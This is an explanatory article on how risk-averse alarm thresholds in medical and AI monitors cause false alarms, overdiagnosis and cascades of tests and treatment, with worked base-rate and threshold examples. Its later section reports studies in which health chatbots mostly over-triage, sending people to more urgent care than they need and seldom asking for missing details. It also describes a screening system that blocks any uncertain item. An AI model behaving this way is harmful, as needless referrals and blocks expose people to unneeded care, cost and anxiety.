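# How risk-averse AI monitoring leads to unnecessary intervention

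## What monitors do and how acting on them can harm

A monitor is a system that tracks a person, a machine or a process and scores how likely a problem is. When the score gets high enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or another program acts on it. Hospitals use AI monitors to look for early signs of infection or cardiac arrest, and companies use similar systems to monitor other AI programs. Most of what we know about early warnings that cause harm comes from medicine, because doctors tested and screened people long before they had AI.

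*Left main trunk coronary artery dissection* (Becker, Galla and Nissen, 2010) describes a 52-year-old woman who came to a community hospital with atypical chest pain, which doesn't follow the usual pattern of heart disease. Her LDL cholesterol and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, were normal. She had a CT angiogram, a scan that images the heart's arteries from outside. The scan was meant to reassure her, according to *False-Positive CT Angiogram Leads to Heart Transplant* (Husten, 2010), but it showed plaque in several places. Her doctors then performed a conventional angiogram, which involves threading a catheter into the arteries, and the procedure tore her left main coronary artery. Surgeons performed an emergency bypass, but the graft failed, and she eventually needed a heart transplant.

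Becker and colleagues called the scan a false positive and the catheterization unnecessary. Several readers who commented on Husten's article thought this blamed the wrong technology, because the catheter did the damage and plaque on a scan should have led to a statin. They have a point, since a scan can't tear an artery. But doctors did the catheterization because of the scan result, and most of the harm from a test comes from what people do in response to it. When does a system built to catch problems early do more harm than good?

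### From signal to outcome

The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example of a monitor because it is widely used. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals ran version 2, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. Every 15 minutes, the model turns 66 features from a patient's electronic record into a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance.

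Each hospital then picks a threshold, the score at which an alert appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic, the developer, suggested 25 as a starting point. But Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless action, and a risk-averse monitor is designed to weigh the miss far more heavily.

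The alert prompts a clinician to consider treating for sepsis. The action is what the clinician then does, typically giving fluids and antibiotics, and the outcome is how the patient fares compared with how they would have fared otherwise.

Studies of a monitor's accuracy usually don't examine what happens after the alarm. Tuttle and colleagues tested the sepsis model in silent mode, so nobody on the ward could see the scores or act on them. This is a sensible way to measure prediction, but it doesn't test how staff respond to an alarm or whether their response helps patients. Products reach the market with those steps still untested. In *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, Schwitzer (2026) quotes the family doctor Kenny Lin on a $249 AI test that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a single mammogram. Lin objects that nobody knows whether more accurate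 risk prediction improves the outcomes patients care about.

### One hundred thousand people

Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 people, of whom 500 have the condition it looks for, so the base rate (the share who have the condition) is 0.5%. The monitor's sensitivity is 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the people who have the condition. Its specificity is also 95%, meaning it correctly leaves 95% of the people without it unflagged.

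| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 | 4,975 | 5,450 |
| No alarm | 25 | 94,525 | 94,550 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The monitor raises 5,450 alarms and 475 of them are correct. The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value, here 475 / 5,450, or 8.7%. More than ten people get a false alarm for each one who gets a true alarm, from a monitor that most people would describe as 95% accurate. In general:

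$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

In this example, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on how common the condition is. If 10% of the people had it, 68% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Part of the disagreement over whether the woman with chest pain should have had her scan is about the base rate. *JACC: Coronary CTAs false-positive rate is a concern*, in Cardiovascular Business, reported on a study of the type of scan she had, which found a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 64% and a positive predictive value of 86%. Those figures imply that about 69% of the people in the study had significant coronary disease. In a group where 10% have it, the scan's positive predictive value would fall to 23%. One commenter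 on Husten's article thought 30% was a fairer starting estimate for someone like her, which would give a predictive value of 54%.

Caution also affected the study's numbers, because its researchers counted any unreadable stretch of artery as positive. They reasoned that doctors would send the patient for a catheter angiogram either way.

AI makes it easy to look for disease in people with no particular reason to have it. For example, a hospital can run software over every scan it takes, whatever the scan was for. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* warns that this has a high false-positive rate because most of the people scanned are unlikely to have the disease the software looks for.

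The odds are less extreme for the sepsis model. In the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalizations, and at a threshold of 25 the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Its predictive value was therefore 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Predictive value depends on specificity as well as the base rate. Of the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the one with the least sepsis did not have the lowest predictive value, because the model's specificity was 96% there, compared with 83% at the system that did.

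Whether a low predictive value causes harm depends on how staff respond to alarms. Six unnecessary bedside checks by a nurse could be worth it to catch one case of sepsis, but six unnecessary catheters probably wouldn't be.

### Four ways acting can harm

A false positive is an alarm for a problem that isn't there. *When Numbers Lie* (Zoubi, 2025) reports on a 33-year-old woman whose blood test in an emergency department showed a hemoglobin of 5 grams per deciliter, less than half the lower limit of normal. Her pulse and blood pressure were fine and she had no sign of bleeding. Her doctors did not want to miss a hemorrhage, so they gave her two units of blood and passed an endoscope into her stomach, where they found no source of bleeding. The next morning her hemoglobin was 14.1. Zoubi traced the false reading to the first sample, which a nurse had taken from an intravenous line instead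 of a fresh vein. A more accurate measurement would have prevented the transfusion and the endoscopy. Likewise, for the 100,000 people, raising the specificity from 95% to 99.9% would cut the false alarms from 4,975 to about 100.

Greater accuracy helps much less with incidental findings, which are abnormalities found while looking for something else or for nothing in particular. *A Just Standard*, an article on the ethics of brain-imaging research, describes how UK Biobank researchers compared two ways of reviewing scans from 1,000 healthy volunteers. In the first, radiographers flagged anything that looked worrying and a radiologist checked the flagged scans. This produced findings in 18 people, 5 of whom turned out to have a serious diagnosis. In the second, a radiologist read every scan, which produced findings in 179 people, 21 of whom turned out to have a serious diagnosis.

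The more expert reading caught 16 serious conditions that the radiographers' flagging had missed. But it also sent another 145 people into follow-up for nothing serious, and many participants reported damage to their emotional well-being, finances or work. A more skilled reader notices more abnormalities of every kind, including the many harmless ones found in healthy people, and making a monitor better at detecting its target does not reduce the number of harmless ones.

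Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025), in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, define overdiagnosis as finding a condition that would never have harmed the person if it had stayed undiscovered. People often confuse this with a false positive, but in overdiagnosis the condition is really present. A large share of the small thyroid cancers that doctors now find, for example, are real tumors that probably would never have caused harm. Greater accuracy reduces false positives but can increase overdiagnosis. Suppose that 200 of the 500 people with the condition would never have noticed it. A perfect monitor would flag all 500 and nobody else, score 100% on every measure defined above, and send those 200 people to treatment that can only hurt them. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, attribute the problem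 to how researchers evaluate tests. Researchers usually ask whether a test detects the disease, not whether it detects the stages of disease that matter. More sensitive tests can increase overdiagnosis because the extra cases they find tend to be mild.

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly or weakly after many alarms that needed no action. This may harm someone whose alarm was correct. Better accuracy helps, but frequent scoring can still produce false alarms. At the University of Michigan, the sepsis model scored the median patient 93 times. Even if only 1% of those scores wrongly crossed the threshold, there would be about one false crossing for that patient. A correct alarm can also need no response because the nurse already knows about the problem.

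Hospitals often deal with this by muting alerts for some hours after one fires. Tuttle and colleagues modeled an eight-hour mute and found that it reduced the model's ability to tell patients about to develop sepsis from the rest almost to chance. Their explanation is that early false alerts are common in patients who go on to develop sepsis, so the mute hides the later alert that would have mattered.

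### Cascades

In the case of the torn artery, one result led to a procedure, the procedure to an operation, and the operation to a transplant. Mold and Stein (1986) named this pattern in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. A cascade is a chain of tests, treatments or other actions that follows from one finding or alarm. It can start with an unnecessary test, an unexpected result, or a patient's or doctor's anxiety, and each step makes the next feel inevitable.

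In some cases the later steps really are necessary. Once the catheter had torn the artery, the bypass was plainly right, and so was the transplant when her heart failed beyond other treatment; only the early steps were optional. Anyone who audits a cascade by checking each decision against the one before it will therefore find most of the decisions justified. Zoubi similarly concludes that the doctors in the case of the diluted blood sample acted reasonably on the number they had.

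Some cascades do a lot of good. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 American internists about chains of care that began with an incidental finding. Nearly all had seen such a chain, and about nine in ten had seen at least one that uncovered something important and treatable.

### Why the harm shows up in groups

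An intervention is unnecessary if the outcome would have been as good or better without it. This is hard to establish for a particular patient, because intervening prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. Once a surgeon removes a small tumor, for example, no one can observe whether it would have grown.

Comparing groups avoids this problem. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 similar people, and only one is monitored. Over ten years, surgeons operate on 300 people in the monitored group and 200 in the other, and 50 people die in each. Monitoring led to 100 extra operations without reducing the total number of deaths, though the operations could have saved a few people and killed as many. But nobody can tell which 100 operations were extra, because all 300 patients had a real diagnosis, most of them survived, and every survivor has some reason to think the operation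 saved them.

*Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans*, from University of Michigan Health, cites a study in which ovarian cancer screening did not reduce deaths compared with the unscreened group, and more than 1,000 women had unnecessary surgery. Comparing the same people before and after screening is simpler but gives weaker evidence. In the population study behind *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI*, participants had 42.7% more biopsies in the two years after their scans and lab tests than in the two years before, and few of the biopsies found cancer. The researchers attributed much of the rise to the findings they had disclosed. Participants' aging might explain some of it, though the researchers doubt that it explains much.

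False positives are a partial exception because a repeat test can sometimes reveal them. A second blood sample exposed the error in Zoubi's patient, so she can know that the transfusion was unnecessary. A repeat test can rarely reveal overdiagnosis, as Bulliard and Chiolero (2015) also point out in *Screening and overdiagnosis*.

### The cost of missing a problem

Monitors exist to catch people like the 25 whom the monitor in the table missed. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and patients who get fluids and antibiotics promptly are less likely to die. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review mostly about the drawbacks of screening, reports that organized mammography screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by around 20–30%. Keck Medicine's *Lung Cancer Care After Surprising MRI* describes a marathon runner whose full-body scan revealed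 a lung cancer that surgeons could still remove. This is a hospital's account of its own patient, and one case can't settle much in either direction, but a policy of never looking would harm people like her.

There is also decent evidence that acting on AI alarms can help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarizes the best of it, a randomized study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An automated warning that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The median patient in that group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

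A larger study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, is harder to interpret because staff chose which patients to respond to. Among 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within a day went on to have a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. The two groups may have differed from the start in ways that the statistical adjustment did not capture.

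A monitor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it does more good than harm. The monitor that raised the 5,450 alarms has 95% sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that early action spares one in ten of the 475 correctly flagged people, or about 48, from serious harm. If the follow-up seriously injures one in a hundred of everyone flagged, it hurts about 55 people, and the monitor does more harm than good. If it injures one in a thousand, it hurts about 5, and the same monitor is well worth having.

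## Why fear of a missed problem lowers the alarm threshold

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, gives a rule for weighing an action's benefits against its harms. The rule gives the probability of disease above which treatment makes sense, and it applies equally well to an alarm in a factory or a data center.

### The treatment threshold

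Suppose a problem is real with probability $p$. Acting brings a benefit $B$ if the problem is real and does harm $H$ if it isn't, both compared with leaving things alone. The average gain from acting is $pB - (1-p)H$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $H$, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a life or a day in hospital. If the benefit of treating a real case is 99 times the harm of treating a non-case, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

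| Benefit to a real case : harm to a non-case | Threshold | False alarms accepted per true one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 : 1 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 99 : 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Harm left out | 0% | No limit |

A threshold of 1% can be sensible. If a missed case usually kills and the treatment is a short course of a safe drug, treating 99 people needlessly to save one is a good trade. But if the designer leaves $H$ out, the threshold is zero and the system intervenes in almost every case, because the probability of a problem is almost never exactly zero. A more accurate monitor doesn't fix this, because it might lower its estimate for a healthy person from 3% to 0.1%, which is still above the threshold.

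The rule also explains why the monitor that raised 5,450 alarms did more harm than good when its follow-up injured one flagged person in a hundred. The net benefit to a real case was 9% (10% minus the 1% injury rate) and the harm to a non-case was 1%, so the threshold was 10%. Only 8.7% of the alarms were correct, too few to justify acting on all of them. With an injury rate of one in a thousand, the threshold falls to 1%, and acting on all the alarms does more good than harm.

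Doctors can usually run a test before they treat, so Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should do nothing. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only between the two, and both thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is.

This gives a monitor a legitimate reason to raise alarms at low probabilities, since an alarm that leads to a blood test needs less justification than one that leads to surgery. But it is hard to decide which harms to count as part of the test. For the woman with the torn artery, they include harm from the catheter as well as the CT scan, and anyone who counts only the scan's radiation will set the threshold too low.

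### Why caution alone does not favor acting

Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion in this sense can raise or lower the alarm threshold, so it does not by itself explain a low one.

In a simple example, health is scored from 0 to 100. A well person scores 100 if left alone and 98 after an unneeded treatment. A sick person scores 50 if left alone and 90 after treatment. The harm is 2 and the benefit is 40, so the threshold probability of sickness above which treatment raises the expected score is 2 / 42, or 4.8%. A common way to model risk aversion is to use the logarithm of the score, which makes a fall near the bottom of the scale count for more than an equal fall near the top. The threshold then drops to 3.3%. Risk aversion favors treatment here because treatment works like insurance, accepting a small loss if the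 person is well to avoid a large one if the person is sick.

Now suppose the treatment has a 2% chance of leaving the patient with a score of 1, and slightly better results the rest of the time, so the averages stay at 98 and 90. Someone who cares only about averages still has a threshold of 4.8%. A risk-averse person's threshold rises to 15%, because the treatment can now cause the worst outcome.

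Pauker and Kassirer's rule covers the risk of misjudging who is ill. *Threshold analysis* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends it to the risk that the treatment fails.

Someone who worries about every bad outcome has no general reason to prefer acting, because interventions can cause losses too. Counting the losses from missed problems while ignoring those from interventions reliably lowers the alarm threshold. A monitor built this way looks cautious but exposes the people it flags to large risks.

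### The price of an earlier alarm

The monitor discussed so far makes one decision about one person, but most monitors watch continuously, and their designers want the alarm to come early. Statisticians in a field called quickest change detection have worked out how raising the alarm earlier increases the rate of false alarms.

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page published in 1954. The monitor keeps a running total $S$. For each new reading $x$, it works out how much more likely that reading would be if something were wrong ($f_1$) than if everything were normal ($f_0$), and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero:

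$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

The alarm sounds when the total $S$ reaches a threshold $h$. Normal readings lower $S$ on average. Once something goes wrong, each reading raises $S$ by $I$ on average, and $I$ is larger when the problem is more obvious. The alarm therefore sounds after roughly $h / I$ readings.

Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer, and it does so very quickly. As *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) explains, setting $h$ to the logarithm of $\gamma$ is enough to guarantee an average of at least $\gamma$ readings between false alarms. Putting the two together gives

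$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{I}$$

Suppose the monitor takes one reading an hour, $I$ is 0.5, and false alarms come once every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the monitor takes about 9.2/0.5, or 18, hours to detect a real problem. Halving the delay to 9 hours requires halving the logarithm to 4.6, which means a false alarm about every 100 hours, or four days. On a ward with 100 such monitors, staff would go from one false alarm every four days to one every hour.

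The formula is approximate and works best when false alarms are rare, so the figures for a real monitor will differ. But a better alarm rule won't avoid the trade-off. Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as the required time between false alarms grows, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes lower limits on the delay for every alarm rule that meets the same limit on false alarms.

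*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that Lorden's measure is pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful readings before the problem starts. Under Pollak's milder measure, CUSUM is still optimal in the limit as false alarms become rare.

Better data help because doubling $I$ halves the delay without adding false alarms. But $I$ is small for the problems that early-warning systems are meant to catch. Most illnesses and equipment faults start out faint, and *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the delay is long for faint changes and short for clear ones.

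Gaining nine hours may be well worth a hundredfold increase in false alarms if the problem is sepsis and each false alarm takes a nurse two minutes, but not if each one shuts down a production line. A designer who gives false alarms no weight has no reason to stop lowering $h$, just as a doctor who leaves out $H$ has no reason to withhold treatment.

### Where one-sided weights come from

Few designers would say that unnecessary interventions are harmless. But choices that seem technical, starting with how developers train the model, often give more weight to avoiding missed problems than to avoiding unnecessary interventions.

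Suppose a developer trains a sepsis model on hospital stays of which 3.3% involve sepsis, the rate in the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied. A model that never predicted sepsis would be right 96.7% of the time but would miss every case. Developers often address this by giving errors on the rare cases more weight in training, commonly the ratio of non-cases to cases, which here is about 29. If the model learns well, its output then reaches 50% when the true probability is only 3.3%. A hospital that sets the alarm at 50% has accepted 29 false alarms for each true alarm among patients at the threshold, probably without knowing it. The weight depends on how rare sepsis is, and would roughly double if sepsis were half as common, but it doesn't account for the harm done by unneeded antibiotics.

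Sensitivity targets have a similar effect. A requirement to catch 95% of cases fixes the threshold, however many false alarms result. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which describes a system that screens text for things like unsafe prompts, classes a miss as a "critical failure" and a false alarm as a lower-priority loss of usefulness. The system blocks or keeps an item whenever the classification is uncertain. Risk is defined as the share of cleared items that were actually dangerous, and a filter can do very well on that measure alone by clearing almost nothing. These priorities are defensible when a false alarm makes a user rephrase a question, but they would be dangerous in a system that stops treatment or calls the police.

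Fear of blame can also lower the alarm threshold. In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The five versions of the case differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had reached the same conclusion. When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors judged against the radiologist. Bernstein told Brown University, in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that such a miss could be worse for a radiologist than a miss with no AI involved.

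Jurors were less harsh on radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This makes sense, because frequent false flags give a radiologist a good reason to overrule the AI. The same team later found that the order of work also matters, and that jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

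The participants read short stories, without the expert witnesses and cross-examination of a real trial. The radiologist had missed something in every version, so the experiment can't show how blame for a miss compares with blame for believing a false flag and ordering a biopsy that punctures a lung. It does suggest that an alarm makes inaction riskier for doctors, because a doctor who misses a bleed after an alarm has also overruled a warning. That gives doctors a reason to act on alarms they don't believe.

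Fines can lower an institution's threshold for raising an alarm, as lawsuits do for a doctor. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that monitor transactions for money laundering and report suspicious ones to the government. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. In a simplified version, filing a report costs the bank $c$, the fine is $F$, and the bank reports whenever the chance of laundering exceeds $c / F$. If a report costs $100 and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. With a fine of $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

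The bank's calculation leaves out investigators' time and the trouble that reports cause innocent customers. Heavier fines can therefore lead to more reports but make them less useful. Suppose a bank files 100 reports a month, of which 30 are real. After fines rise, it files 2,000, of which 40 are real. An agency that has time to investigate only 100, and can't tell which are the strongest, would on average go from finding 30 cases to finding two, even though the bank reported 10 more real cases. Takáts concluded that the evidence on bank reporting fits the model.

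Pressure to report doesn't always dilute information. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that had not been inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspection may also teach a bank to recognize laundering, which a larger fine on its own does not. The result doesn't refute Takáts's argument, which is about excessive fines, but it means that a rise in alarms is poor evidence that the alarms have become worse.

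### Do health chatbots lean toward acting?

If fear of a miss shapes AI systems in this way, health chatbots should err mostly toward recommending too much care. Researchers can check this by giving chatbots cases with known answers and counting the errors in both directions. In triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, advice to do too little is called under-triage and advice to do too much is called over-triage.

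*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It used 960 prompts, made from 60 patient descriptions by varying details such as race, sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a tool for doctors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models information in stages, as a patient might in conversation.

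| Study | System | Too little action | Too much action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of emergencies | 64.8% of nonurgent cases |
| Jia and colleagues | OpenEvidence | 12.5% of emergencies | 68.0% of nonurgent cases |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% of emergencies | 53.8% of routine cases |
| Hua and colleagues | GPT-5.5, told to be safe and brief | 5.5% of cases needing professional care | 56.9% of cases not needing it, or not yet |
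| Hua and colleagues | Gemini Pro, told to be safe and brief | 63.7% of cases needing professional care | 14.6% of cases not needing it, or not yet |

Most of these systems lean toward acting. The psychiatric chatbots made 786 errors, and 763 of them overstated the urgency. The imbalance was smaller when Weilnhammer and colleagues used cases on which clinicians mostly agreed and scored the chatbots against the clinicians' ratings. In that test, 214 errors overstated the urgency and 37 understated it.

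But there are large exceptions. Gemini Pro missed most of the cases that needed care. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, three chatbots under-triaged 10.0% to 22.2% of cases and over-triaged 7.8% to 11.1%. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that three chatbots under-triaged between 8% and 22% of high-risk respiratory cases. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports both kinds of error, with under-triage of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage of 8% to 29%.

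The best-known exception, ChatGPT Health's 51.6% miss rate, is also the least reliable. It is based on 64 responses about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool made no such errors on 128 prompts about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the basic versions of those emergency cases. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original answer form, 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter. Every free-text miss fell in the category "within 24 to 48 hours", but many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency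 department if a glucose reading was high or the symptoms came back. Whether these answers count as under-triage depends partly on the scorer.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, investigated why the systems differ by applying Pauker and Kassirer's rule in reverse. They asked a model how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They then found the probability threshold that best explained the model's recommendations and used it to infer how the model weighed the two errors. For example, a model that sends people to the emergency department whenever the probability exceeds about 9% behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

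Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the four models that Yamin and colleagues compared most closely assigned the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. They differed mostly in their threshold for referral. With no instructions about priorities, models gave missed emergencies moderately to much more weight than wasted visits, while ChatGPT Health's published answers were near the opposite extreme. Its threshold only partly explains those answers, because it caught fewer emergencies than its reported underlying model's probability estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false referrals. The researchers couldn't test the product itself, whose settings are not public.

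Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also over-triaged more, as the threshold account predicts. The researchers then worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as treating one of its urgency levels as the level below. On new messages describing the same cases, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot became worse at catching emergencies. Much of the extra urgency had therefore not helped the chatbots catch emergencies on this test. It is unknown whether the corrections would work on other cases.

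The models in *CARE-Bench* were weak at a different step, asking for more information when a patient had not yet given enough for any recommendation. Asking is the chatbot's equivalent of testing between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, and few tests take less effort. Even when instructed to be safe and brief, the models asked in only 33.5% of such cases, and most often recommended a nonurgent visit to a professional instead. Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. When Jia and colleagues added measurements such as lab results, OpenEvidence's under-triage fell from 25% to zero and its over-triage from 78.7% to 57.8%.

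Over-triage can also change what people decide for themselves. In the randomized trial in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants judged cases before and after consulting either ChatGPT or Ada, a dedicated symptom checker. The share of self-care cases they recognized fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT and rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada. Recognition of emergencies rose in both groups, but neither increase was statistically significant.

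A vague request for safety can move the alarm threshold in either direction. In *CARE-Bench*, a short instruction of this kind cut the share of needed care that Claude Opus 4.7 missed from 28.8% to 4.8%, but raised its unnecessary referrals from 34.1% to 48.0%. It had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, raising missed care from 6.2% to 17.8% and cutting unnecessary referrals from 61.8% to 35.0%.

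Stating how much weight each error should get works better, at least in capable models. Yamin and colleagues told models how many times worse a missed emergency was than a wasted visit. GPT-5.4 followed the ratio closely, and Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough. Small models running without step-by-step reasoning barely adjusted theirs.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in four older models. They asked the models to predict diabetes under 11 cost ratios and three wordings. The models' internal activity reflected both the patient's risk and which error the prompt described as worse, but the answers shifted correctly as the costs grew in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. Often, raising the cost of either error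 moved the answer in the same direction. A hospital that writes "a miss is ten times worse" into a prompt still has to measure the threshold the model uses.

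## How one alarm leads to more tests and treatment

A low alarm threshold does harm mainly because false alarms are hard to rule out. Checking an alarm often means another test, which can produce a worrying result of its own. *Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) describes a healthy 30-year-old, Rodrigo, whose doctor hears a heart murmur at an annual checkup. The murmur is probably harmless, but the doctor orders an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The scan suggests high blood pressure in the lungs, so Rodrigo sees a cardiologist and then goes into the hospital, where doctors pass a catheter into the right side of his heart to measure the pressure directly and find that it is normal.

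Each step followed sensibly from the one before. The reasons for going on change along the way, though, and some are better than others.

### Why it is hard to stop

A cascade of tests and treatment can start when a scan shows an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018) pooled results from 240 studies in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*. They found such abnormalities on 45% of chest CTs, 34% of cardiac MRIs and 22% of brain MRIs, but on only 2% of whole-body PET scans. In the breast, 42% of these findings were cancer, compared with almost none in the brain and adrenal glands. Results varied widely between studies, so these figures are rough averages.

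Many incidental findings need no action. *Incidental findings associated with MRI of the hand and wrist* reports unexpected findings in 22.9% of 2,138 scans, but only 3.1% of scans had one that needed further investigation or treatment. Follow-up was more common in *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*, a study from a Saudi hospital. About one in five emergency scans had an incidental finding, and doctors referred one in three of those patients for further evaluation.

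Uncertain findings cause much of the trouble. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* (Gibson, Paul and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of adults without symptoms. About 3.9% had a potentially serious finding on a brain and body scan, and including findings of unclear importance raised this to 12.8%. Radiologists set up a scan to answer a particular question, so it often can't show what an unrelated spot is. In the few studies that followed people up, 48 of 234 potentially serious findings led to a serious diagnosis.

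Once a finding is in the report, a doctor has to decide what to do about it, and ignoring it could later look negligent. Yee writes in *Primary care doctors want help with incidental findings* that these doctors sometimes follow up findings they believe are benign because they lack experience with the condition, dislike ambiguity or have an anxious patient.

The cheapest response is to repeat the test. This works well for one-off errors, such as the diluted blood sample, but badly when the cause is a lasting feature of the person. Suppose doctors run the monitor again on the 4,975 people who got false alarms in the earlier example. If the errors were pure chance, only 249 people would get a second alarm. If half the false alarms came from something permanent, such as an old scar, about 2,600 would. A second abnormal result looks like confirmation even when it has the same harmless cause as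 the first. If the second result is normal, the doctor has two conflicting results and a reason to order a third test.

A scan can resolve the concern it was ordered for and also turn up new ones. Stacie Dusetzina, a health policy professor at Vanderbilt University, summarized a study of nearly 20,000 privately insured women who had either a mammogram or a breast MRI, which is more sensitive. Per 100 women, the MRI group later had 39 more breast-related tests, visits and other events than the mammogram group, and nearly 20 more events unrelated to the breast. Insurance claims don't record why a woman had an MRI, but doctors recommend it mainly for women at high risk, so some of the extra care was probably needed.

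After several abnormal results, a biopsy or a catheter may be the only way to confirm or rule out disease. The doctor then has better reason to continue than at any earlier step, because the chance of disease is higher. If the procedure causes a serious complication, such as the torn artery, doctors must treat it.

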